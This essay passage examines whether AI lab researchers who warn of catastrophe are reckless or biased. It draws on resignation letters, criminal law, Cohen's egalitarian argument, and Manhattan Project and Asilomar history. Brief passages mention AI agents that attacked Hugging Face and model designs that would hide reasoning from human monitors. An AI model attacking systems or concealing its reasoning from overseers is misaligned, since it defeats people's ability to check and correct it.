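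The lawsuit experiment is a closer match, because lab staff and their critics read much the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. But the students were assigned to their sides at random, whereas researchers choose their employers. Someone may work at Anthropic because she already thought it was careful, so her good opinion of it doesn't show that the job biased her. A better test would record applicants' beliefs before they apply, then compare those who got an offer with those who narrowly missed one. If the successful applicants had become more optimistic about the lab than the others a year later, the job would be the most likely reason, though they would also have learned more about the lab.

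Until somebody runs such a test, the best evidence comes from people who describe their own reasoning after they have left.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He resigned in the late summer of 2026. On 1 December, he explained in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that he had left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

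He thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he doesn't accuse his colleagues of greed. He worries that if people believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic to them, and so does weakening a safety rule that might cause it to fall behind. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk its position.

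In Zarkesh's account, belief in the group's goodness makes a questionable act look good in itself. This differs from moral licensing, in which people know they are doing something slightly bad but feel they have earned it.

He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company wasn't sure it should do capabilities research. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also mentions that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and that it reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company doesn't store its customers' data.

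Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation, the precedents it has set for safety and transparency, and its efforts to warn people of the danger. He regards the outside evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of capabilities staff to safety as real sacrifices. But he thinks the company has done harm by pushing the frontier, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and by helping Chinese labs, which can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. He also thinks its hawkish attitude to competitors and China has held back cooperation.

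Zarkesh's most interesting claim is that the harm and the distrust reinforce each other. Anthropic has a reason to go on thinking badly of its rivals, because thinking better of them would weaken its justification for staying at the frontier. Its employees have a similar reason, because people who have built their identity on doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work does harm. Zarkesh describes a position in which "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He says he didn't see how much motivated reasoning he had been doing until he left. According to IT之家, he called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, but didn't realise that its distrust might be turning important partners into enemies.

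Zarkesh applies this to a recent decision by OpenAI. On 22 November the company published figures on how well its models predict text, which labs normally guard because they show how fast pretraining is improving. OpenAI proposed using such measures to help pace the whole industry. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch". He concedes that the measure is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and that OpenAI may favour it because it suits OpenAI. But he fears that his former colleagues will find a reasonable objection to every such proposal, and will struggle to tell whether they are objecting out of concern about safety or a wish to stay ahead.

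To see how much this could matter, suppose an Anthropic employee thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI would keep to an agreement to slow down. She also thinks a trustworthy rival would publish such figures 60% of the time and an untrustworthy one 20% of the time. If OpenAI publishes them, she should raise her estimate to 56%, which is enough to make slowing down the better choice in the assurance game described earlier. If she dismisses the disclosure as a tactic, she stays at 30% and keeps racing. But if an untrustworthy rival would have published the figures half the time, she should raise her estimate only to 34%, and her suspicion is more or less correct. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't show that she is biased, but she is if she would have called the disclosure a tactic whatever OpenAI had done.

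According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh now regards his old attitude to Sam Altman as "far too cynical". He criticises Amodei for referring dismissively to OpenAI's disclosure, and argues that a company can't lead people by example once it has alienated them. He wants Altman and Amodei to talk to each other more, and urges his former colleagues to meet people elsewhere in the industry.

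Coxon had described the same belief in September, in posts that The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reprints. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes, which lends some support to the distrust Zarkesh regrets. Zarkesh grants that this distrust has historical reasons, and that he used to be frightened by how lightly OpenAI seemed to take some risks.

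Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Business Insider. Anthropic's defenders could say that the letter explains why the company might distrust its rivals even if they were trustworthy, but doesn't show that they are trustworthy. They could also point out that Anthropic announced its own slowdown the day before Zarkesh published, which is hard to reconcile with a company that can't bear to fall behind.

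### People who leave have interests too

Another Anthropic researcher had written about these pressures ten months earlier. Mrinank Sharma led the company's Safeguards Research Team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In February 2026 he posted a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril", and not only from AI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quotes him saying he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both "within myself" and within the company, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no examples, so his letter is evidence that one senior person felt such pressure, but not of what it led to.

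Landymore writes in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that resignations like Sharma's are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving, or for a new company that promises to be safer. He adds that if Sharma had an ulterior motive, it seemed to have little to do with AI, since he hoped to study poetry.

Critics can also benefit from what they say. A dramatic warning brings interviews, invitations and the admiration of people who already agreed, and a professional critic of AI labs would find it awkward to conclude that they are doing a good job. Someone who has given up a fortune in shares also has a strong motive to believe the decision was right. By his own account, Zarkesh became more convinced of his reservations during hundreds of conversations after he left. His theory of why Anthropic's staff can't see their own bias applies equally well to him.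 He may have learned a lot from those conversations, or he may have been swayed by new friends and the wish to defend his decision to leave.

These influences don't make anyone's conclusion false. A salesman who earns commission on smoke alarms may be right that you need one. His commission is a reason to trust his word less, but finding out whether he is right takes evidence about house fires. Similarly, a researcher's shares in her lab are a reason to discount her assurance that it is careful, but not to discount a safety test that outsiders can repeat.

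Much of the argument for frontier work can't be checked. People have to take somebody's word for how a lab's managers behave under pressure, or how close a rival is. The speaker's motives matter most on these points, and a researcher ought to be as suspicious of her own word as of anyone else's.

### Checks a researcher can use

A researcher could start by writing down, before she joins a lab, what would make her leave. This helps because standards tend to slip gradually. Somebody who joined Anthropic early might have written that she would leave if it began pushing the frontier forward. She would then have had to decide openly whether to leave, instead of getting used to each new strategy as it came.

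The conditions need to be specific enough that another person could tell whether they had been met. "If the lab stops taking safety seriously" will never be met, because there will always be some evidence that the lab is still serious. "If the lab releases a model that failed one of its own safety tests" is much better. She can still rewrite her conditions, just as a company can rewrite its safety policy, and sometimes she should, since nobody can foresee everything. It would be harder to rewrite them for bad reasons if she gave a copy to a friend outside the industry and agreed to explain any change.

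Some experimental evidence supports using outside reviewers. When Lind and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment on avoiding information, with a charity receiving the money, they told people that a third person might show them the consequences anyway, and 94% then chose to look for themselves. For a researcher, the third person could be someone who has left her lab, or someone she respects at a rival lab. A colleague is less useful, because he probably has the same shares and the same friends. The reviewer will have biases of his own, and she can't show him confidential work, which may be what he most needs to see. But she can take an afternoon to write him a list of the weakest points in her case for staying, which is close to the exercise that worked on the students in the lawsuit experiment.

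A researcher who gives away her equity removes one motive, but she still has her salary, her status and her friends. A promise to give away equity helps only if it is binding, since a vague intention to donate is easy to abandon once the shares are worth millions. One lab employee has described a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, the most their employer would match.

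Zarkesh's letter illustrates how a pledge like that can backfire. If she has promised her shares to a charity that prevents malaria, every rise in the share price will save children's lives, so she will still have a reason, though an unselfish one, to want her lab to win. To remove the bias, she would have to sell the shares as soon as she can or ask for pay that doesn't depend on the company's success, which few labs are likely to offer. Giving up equity does make her more believable to other people, because they can see the sacrifice even though they can't see her reasoning.

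A researcher's easiest check on her own judgement is to ask what evidence would make her leave. If she can't think of any, she isn't staying because of the evidence. She should also ask whether she would ever hear about the evidence she does name. For example, if she would resign over a concealed safety failure, she is relying on somebody to tell her about it.

The question is easy to cheat at, because she can always name something that will never happen. Cheating is harder if she takes the last thing her lab did that made her uneasy and imagines reading that a rival had done it. If she sees Anthropic's weakening of a safety rule as a difficult compromise, but would have seen the same change at OpenAI as proof of recklessness, she has found a bias without anyone having to measure it. She should also take the last safety measure by a rival that she dismissed as a publicity stunt, and imagine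 that her own lab had introduced it.

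## Whether admitting the danger makes the work worse

Hubinger said publicly that AI has a better than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, and he kept working at Anthropic. A writer for Zeteo called it "a portrait of capitalist nihilism" that people like him keep doing this work. But his post didn't make AI more dangerous. It only showed what he knew, so a critic who thinks the admission matters has to explain why knowing about the danger, or admitting it, makes the work worse.

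### What the law makes of knowing

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that many American states have drawn on, a person acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently if he should be aware of such a risk but isn't. Recklessness also requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, and negligence requires a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take, so ordinary carelessness is not enough for either. A person causes a death knowingly only if he is practically certain that his conduct will cause it, so a researcher who puts the risk at 10% is at most reckless.

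Suppose two mechanics each return a car with faulty brakes. One forgot to check them, while the other found the fault and handed over the keys anyway. The cars are equally dangerous, but the second mechanic is more to blame because he knew enough to prevent an accident and chose not to. Hawaii based its criminal law on the Model Penal Code, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* similarly describes negligence as the least blameworthy of the four mental states because the person didn't notice the risk.

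Deliberate ignorance doesn't offer much legal protection. When a crime requires knowledge of some fact, the Code treats a person as knowing it if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless she actually believes it is false. A manager who strongly suspects that a model failed its safety tests can't protect himself by telling his staff not to send him the results.

Knowing about a risk isn't enough to make someone reckless. The Code's drafters, whom the Hawaii commentary quotes, describe a surgeon who performs an operation that he knows will very probably kill the patient. He isn't reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. He takes a much larger risk than 10%, and most people would admire him for trying.

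Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that courts judge the two halves of recklessness differently. Awareness is subjective, so the defendant herself must have known of the risk. Justification is objective, and her belief that the risk was worth taking doesn't help her if a reasonable person would not have taken it. A researcher who publicly accepts Hubinger's estimate has conceded awareness. She is then reckless unless one of the justifications already discussed succeeds, such as Dana's claim that her work makes the race safer. Piet has no such justification, so his admission leaves him in a much worse position than Dana.

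### Saying nothing would be worse

Speaking up can't make a researcher more reckless, because one who accepts the same estimate and keeps it to herself is just as aware of the danger. Speaking up also gives other people a chance to respond. Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within a day and that dozens of politicians called for new safety rules.

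*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* gives an example of silence by comparing two statements by Sam Altman. The page is on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Before Congress in 2023 he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity, but did not mention that threat. He signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction the same year, so he wasn't hiding his view from everybody, but legislators were the people best placed to act on it.

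If the public treats admitting the danger as the offence, labs will have a reason to discourage their staff from admitting it, or from estimating the risk at all. The public would then know less, and the models would be just as dangerous.

However, a warning doesn't excuse what the speaker does next. A columnist in Salon imagines a cable car at the top of a steep hill in San Francisco. Nobody can see where the tracks lead, so nobody should release the brakes. A man who shouts "Look out!" and then releases them is better than one who releases them quietly, because people below may jump clear, but he is still to blame for whatever the car hits. Nobody could escape extinction, so a warning about it helps only if it leads people to prevent it.

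Warnings are also of limited use without evidence that outsiders can check. METR reported in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own AI research. That is a respectable reason for someone who fears a race, but the redactions leave the public with little means of judging a frightening conclusion.

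### Asking for brakes while accelerating

In an essay published two days after Coxon resigned, Thompson asks why people build what they say might destroy the world. In July more than 1,000 people, including Amodei and senior researchers at OpenAI, had signed an open letter about the danger of AI progress outrunning human control. Thompson says most of them then went back to work. He describes them as "begging the world to force them to hit the brakes" while pressing the accelerator as hard as they can in their own work. He imagines a future species reading their essays as we read an AI agent's written reasoning, and concluding that the writers were delusional.

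The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked a similar question about rich people who believe in equality, including himself. In *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, a lecture also published as *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich* (2000), he asks how someone can believe in equality, keep her money, and also think she is living up to her principles. He doesn't doubt that such people believe in equality, since people often do what they think is wrong.

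Cohen separates excuses from justifications. Someone with an excuse still ought to have acted differently but deserves less blame, while someone with a justification did nothing wrong. Hinton's remark that discovery was too sweet is at best an excuse. Researchers who call for a binding slowdown usually offer a justification, arguing that the slowdown should apply to everyone and that stopping alone would achieve little.

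Thomas Nagel, another philosopher, had defended people who would accept a compulsory tax for the poor but won't give the same amount voluntarily, partly on the grounds that deciding to give places an excessive burden on the will. Cohen answers that a standing order at the bank removes most of this burden. He imagines a voter with two forms. The first is a vote for a party that will tax her, and it counts only if it decides the election. The second is an order to give away the same sum, and it takes effect only if the party loses. Signing either takes the same resolve, so she can't sign the first and refuse the second on the grounds that it takes too much will. Similarly, a researcher who would vote for a law that ended her project can't excuse staying by saying that the decision to resign is too hard.

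Nagel's other reason was that people fall behind their peers if they give and others don't, and Cohen thinks this has some merit. A father who gives his money away has to explain to his daughter Molly why Johnny's dad bought Johnny a new bicycle and she isn't getting one. A lab that stops alone also falls behind, and may leave the danger almost unchanged. So a lab in the two-lab game described earlier can consistently ask for a rule that binds both labs and keep racing until that rule takes effect.

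Whether a researcher can use this defence depends on why she wants the rule. Cohen points out that someone who dislikes inequality because it divides society can say that her own donations wouldn't heal the division. The defence is harder to use for someone who thinks inequality is unjust, because the money she keeps is part of the injustice. Similarly, a researcher who wants a slowdown only because a joint one would reduce the risk can say that stopping alone wouldn't. The defence is harder for her to use if she thinks nobody is entitled to expose others to such a risk, because her own work helps to expose them.

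Frontier AI researchers also do more than keep their money. Cohen grew up among communists in Montreal. A few of them were capitalists, and one had a reputation as a tough boss in the garment industry. Cohen takes seriously several defences of being rich, but he sees no way to reconcile communism with being tough on one's own workers. A capabilities researcher who wants the law to halt capabilities research resembles that boss, because she is doing what she objects to.

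*If You’re an Egalitarian … so What?* (2022) discusses critics' objection that Cohen demands too much of people. The objection carries less weight when applied to AI researchers. An egalitarian who took Cohen's question seriously might have to live on an average income for the rest of her life, but a pretraining researcher could move to another well-paid job.

The defence fails completely for a company that works against the rule it asks for. A lab can't blame the lack of a law if its own lobbyists helped defeat one, or say it is waiting for its rivals if it turns down their offer to slow down on equal terms. The defence also fails for a lab that does more than keep up. A driver who wants a lower speed limit may reasonably keep pace with the traffic until the law changes, but not overtake everyone and boast about it. Thompson thinks the labs' announcements of accelerating progress often come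 close to bragging.

Zeteo's writer accuses Anthropic of wanting a rule that is far too weak. Anthropic supports a draft bill that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The writer takes this to mean that a model may kill up to 50 people. That seems unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't by itself make smaller harms lawful, and 50 deaths is far short of extinction. It would be more damaging if Anthropic had worked to stop a stricter bill.

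Cohen's final defence is the closest to Dana's. A rich egalitarian might keep her money because it gets her invited to parties where she can lobby the police commissioner. Cohen thinks it would be dogmatic to say that this is never a good reason, but it doesn't justify someone who goes to the parties and never lobbies him. Likewise, a researcher who stays at a lab for her influence there should be able to say when she last used it.

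### Whether the warnings are advertising

Some people think the warnings are a sales technique, which would be worse than hypocrisy because a hypocrite may at least believe the warning she ignores. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk about extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. He adds that the talk distracts people from the harm AI already does. Others suspect that the big companies want rules only they could satisfy, to shut out competitors.

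Some evidence suggests the warnings don't hurt business. Two days after Coxon resigned, Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that the prospect of an apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish". Anthropic's slowdown didn't put investors off either. According to the Salon columnist, Altman warned electricity companies about AI attacks on the grid while pitching them OpenAI products.

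People with nothing to sell also warn about AI, which counts against the marketing theory. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the AI Impacts survey, whose median answer was 10%, drew mostly on academics with no company affiliation. In the same survey, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. He also notes that the heads of the labs were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

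This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the early warnings may have brought in money too. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that executives in 2015 could probably attract attention and tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. Altman wrote his warning shortly before he co-founded OpenAI.

Warnings are also a risky way to sell anything. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* lists harms to the labs, including calls for pauses and trouble for their stock market listings, and concludes that if this is marketing, "it's a massive failure". Anthropic's successful listing in November suggests that the damage was smaller than the article claims. The article also notes that whistleblowers can build good careers from podcasts and book deals. Coxon denied that the warnings were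 a marketing stunt, though someone taking part in a stunt would deny it too. He gave up Anthropic shares to say it, which is more persuasive than the denial itself.

I find the most plausible account in 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report of a discussion among TechCrunch's editors. One of them, Kirsten Korosec, suggests that the warnings may unintentionally show off a model's abilities, since nobody fears losing control of a weak system. The people giving the warnings can therefore be frightened even if their employers profit. Her colleague Sean O'Kane adds that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face seem more like companies failing to control their own models than like careful publicity.

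The marketing theory also fits poorly with the charge of recklessness. Someone who says AI may kill everyone but privately thinks this is nonsense is lying, but they aren't consciously disregarding a risk, because they don't believe it exists. If they are wrong, they may be negligent. Zeteo's writer wonders whether the people inside the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and adds "Maybe both?" Some may be doing one and some the other, but a critic has to choose which accusation to make against any one person.

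Many people may only partly believe in the danger they describe. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that some builders accept the arguments in the abstract without really expecting anyone to die. Its evidence is that they don't show the grief or horror the belief ought to bring, which the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood". Some researchers chat at work about a 10% risk of catastrophe, which is 10,000 times the maximum that bridge engineers generally aim for, a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

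Researchers' calmness is weak evidence that they don't believe in the danger, since people get used to almost anything, and surgeons, for example, need to stay calm when lives are at stake. Even if researchers only half believe their own warnings, that doesn't excuse them. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% without ever picturing what it would mean has still heard about the risk, repeated it to others, and continued the work.

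### If the estimates are worthless

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such numbers have almost no basis. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reissued in 2026, they ask how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing resembling human extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can calculate much of the risk from asteroids because they understand how asteroids move, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. That leaves personal judgement, and they say a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

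The estimates vary. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes a group of nine forecasters who put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In a larger study, 89 people with good forecasting records and other experts put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports that Hinton recently called 10% "not unreasonable" and then said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

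Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and the danger turns out never to have existed. A researcher who believed in a 10% risk and carried on for the money would have endangered nobody, but would still have acted selfishly. Similarly, imagine a host who thinks there is a 10% chance that a bottle of wine is poisoned, but serves it to his guests because he doesn't want to pay for another. Even if the wine turns out to be fine, the guests shouldn't eat there again, because he was willing to risk their lives to save money.

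In such cases, philosophers distinguish what is wrong given the facts from what is wrong given a person's beliefs. The standard example comes from Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not completely cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe A, even though she knows that either B or C would be better for him. If B is the cure, she ought to prescribe B given the facts, but A given what she believes.

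Suppose a full cure is worth 100, partial relief 90, and death −1,000. Prescribing B is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −450 on average, while prescribing A is certain to be worth 90.

Judging people only by their own beliefs excuses anyone who has talked herself into thinking the danger is tiny. The legal idea of negligence partly solves this problem, because it also takes into account what she should have known.

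| | The danger is real | The danger isn't real |
|---|---|---|
| **She believes in it** | She endangers everyone, recklessly unless she has a justification | She endangers nobody, but acts as wrongly by her own lights |
| **She doesn't believe in it** | She endangers everyone, negligently if she should have known | She endangers nobody and has no reason to think otherwise |

So a researcher can't escape blame by hoping her estimate is wrong, and she has to act on it as long as she believes it. If Narayanan and Kapoor convince her that it is baseless, she should give it up and stop repeating it in public.

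She might object that she can't act on a number nobody can calculate. The philosopher Feldman, who also uses Jackson's example, raises a similar problem for utilitarians. Some of them tell people to maximise expected value because nobody can foresee the actual results of an act, but Feldman thinks this doesn't make their theory any more practical.

But Jill doesn't need an exact probability. If p is the chance that B kills John, B is the better choice only when 100(1 − p) − 1,000p is more than 90, which means p must be below about 0.9%. She would prescribe the same drug whether p was 5% or 50%, so she only has to ask whether she has good grounds to think it is below 0.9%. In the same way, a researcher who rejects an estimate of 10% as guesswork must also reject a reassuring estimate of 0.01%, and she needs a low estimate like that to claim that the risk is small enough to take. Narayanan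 and Kapoor themselves limit their criticism to public policy, and allow that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

Jackson's case may also favor caution more than real life does, because Jill has a safe drug to prescribe. Bostrom would say that humanity's disease is fatal, so drug A only makes the patient comfortable while he dies. Dana would say that if she doesn't prescribe drug B, a more careless doctor will. Both replies could be right, but each depends on further estimates at least as shaky as Hubinger's.

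In an earlier essay, Thompson argued that AI's risks justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, agree that people will misuse AI, but they think such restrictions have significant drawbacks and are easy to get around, and would rather strengthen society's defences. If they are right, Thompson may have the complaint backwards. The researcher's work may be acceptable, and her mistake is to call for restrictions. She can't use this argument in her own defence, though, unless she no longer believes her own warning.

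## What researchers owe the public

A researcher who believes her own warning could resign, refuse a project, complain to her managers, go to a regulator or organise her colleagues. Her choice depends partly on whether scientists have duties that other people lack.

The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks scientists have the same basic duty as everyone else, which is to avoid being reckless or negligent. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she considers whether their profession could excuse them from it. Her argument runs roughly like this:

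1. Everyone must take reasonable care not to harm others.
2. Doing science doesn't cancel this duty, because knowledge isn't worth more than everything else that research might damage.
3. Other people could take over the duty only if they watched the research closely enough to foresee its effects and had the power to stop it.
4. So scientists must either carry the duty themselves or give up much of their freedom to decide what to work on.

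Some professions excuse people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about her client's guilt, but a prosecutor and a judge are there to protect everyone else. Nobody at a frontier lab protects the public in this way unless the lab gives outsiders access.

OpenAI's dealings with outside evaluators show how much freedom a lab would have to give up. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of what Sam Altman promised in September. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain staff, and won't check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. While outsiders have so little access, they can't take over the duty of care from OpenAI's researchers.

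### Leaving it to the government

The opposing view is that researchers should do their jobs and let governments and employers decide what to do with the results. The physicist Edward Teller took this position in July 1945, when he declined to sign a petition about the use of the atomic bomb. He wrote that happening to have worked on the bomb gave scientists no special say in how to use it. Two years later another physicist, Percy Bridgman, argued that making scientists responsible for the uses of their discoveries would burden them unfairly and restrict their freedom.

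This view has some merit. Nobody elected the staff of Anthropic, and being good at pretraining doesn't make a person wise about public policy. If researchers sabotaged every project they disliked, a few thousand unusual people would decide what technology everyone else may have.

But a researcher who refuses to work on a project doesn't forbid it, since the lab can ask someone else and the government can still fund it. Teller's position that politicians should decide also requires researchers to tell the government what they know, because it can't make a sensible decision about a danger that only the labs understand.

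Professional codes call for more than candour. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, revised its code of ethics in 2018. The code makes the public good the primary consideration and obliges members to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, members may need to blow the whistle, but only after careful assessment, since mistaken reports also do harm. The code calls for extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must keep reassessing them as people use it, or not deploy it.

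According to Hubinger, Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligent system, so deploying one would violate that last rule. However, the ACM can only expel its members. Researchers need neither membership nor a licence to train a model, so expulsion wouldn't stop their work the way losing a licence stops a doctor from treating patients.

### Rotblat, Szilard and Asilomar

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying. He left around Christmas, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds before Hiroshima.

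Rotblat explained his decision to leave four decades later in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. As he remembered it, the most common reason others gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives, and some feared for their careers.

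Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on the bomb. The project employed thousands of other scientists and engineers, and those who might have followed him never heard his reasons. Still, he had justified his work by the threat of a German bomb, and he stopped when Germany dropped out of the race. Dana, who works on capabilities to keep her lab ahead of less careful ones, should be ready to do the same if her reason for working disappears. Frontier AI differs because the rivals are still racing. Rotblat also worked for one government in wartime and had no shares to give up.

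In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who helped persuade the United States to investigate the bomb, asked physicists in several countries to keep their nuclear fission results secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published. One group's refusal was enough to end the effort, even though far fewer people worked on fission than work on AI today and nobody was making money from it.

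In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others at the project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it up, and Truman did not see it before the bombs fell. By then the scientists had given the army nearly everything it needed from them, so they had little left to bargain with.

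Frontier researchers are in a better position than Szilard was. They can reach the public in minutes, though their contracts restrict what they may reveal. Their labs also still need them, but may not if AI takes over AI research. The labs could then ignore their staff as easily as Groves ignored Szilard's petition.

Biologists once paused research they thought might be dangerous. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, the whole field complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment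 for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this agreement the following year. The dangers proved much smaller than people had feared.

The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments shows that scientists can stop promising research before anyone has been hurt. But researchers gave up little, because the pause covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted months. Most of them worked at public institutions and depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. Anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results, whereas an AI lab can keep a training run secret and still sell the model. Paul Berg, who helped organize the 1975 Asilomar conference on the research, wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that such a meeting would be harder to repeat, since many scientists now work for companies where commercial considerations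 come first.

Another difference is that biologists could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Nobody has an equivalent for AI agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to goes wrong. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to complain.

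Managers listen more carefully to objections from researchers who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the researchers who care most go first, and those who remain are less likely to object. A lab could lose its most worried researchers this way and become more reckless, even if each of them had a good reason to leave.

Hirschman also noticed that some organisations do harm that nobody escapes by leaving. A customer can stop eating at a bad restaurant, but a researcher who quits a frontier lab is as exposed to extinction as before, so she has a reason to stay and argue. Hirschman warned that this reasoning can trap people. He was thinking of American officials who stayed in government during the Vietnam War. The worse the organisation's conduct gets, the more important it seems to stay and prevent something worse.

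### Refusing tasks and objecting inside

The least risky way for a researcher to resist is to turn down a particular task. If she has rare skills, she can often do this without losing her job, though she may lose influence or a promotion. If her manager can give the task to somebody else, her refusal achieves little unless others join her. In 2018 nine Google engineers declined to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. According to Bloomberg, management postponed the feature.

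Objecting internally carries little risk at first and lets a researcher use confidential information without leaking it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, thinks objections work fairly well at AI companies, because many people there want to do the right thing and managers fear losing staff who conclude that their leaders don't. His example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, the government could halt training only by persuading a single court that danger was imminent, and any order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have overridden many state AI laws. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws. Wiblin thinks the changes are still too weak and urges Anthropic's staff to keep pressing. Most of the criticism he describes was public, though, so the episode is better evidence that outside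 pressure works than that raising concerns privately with a manager does.

People who have tried objecting from inside AI labs give less encouraging accounts. In the frominside.ai interviews that Palisade Research released in September, employees said the labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, according to The Jerusalem Post. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said teams there had become more isolated from one another before she left in 2024, which made it harder to influence the direction of the technology.

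On 1 October 2026, OpenAI gave its staff another reason to hesitate by firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had been using disappearing messages with him.

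The three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about designs that could make models more capable but harder to monitor. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, which gives people a chance to notice when one is planning something it shouldn't. A model that did more of its reasoning internally would leave less written reasoning for people to check.

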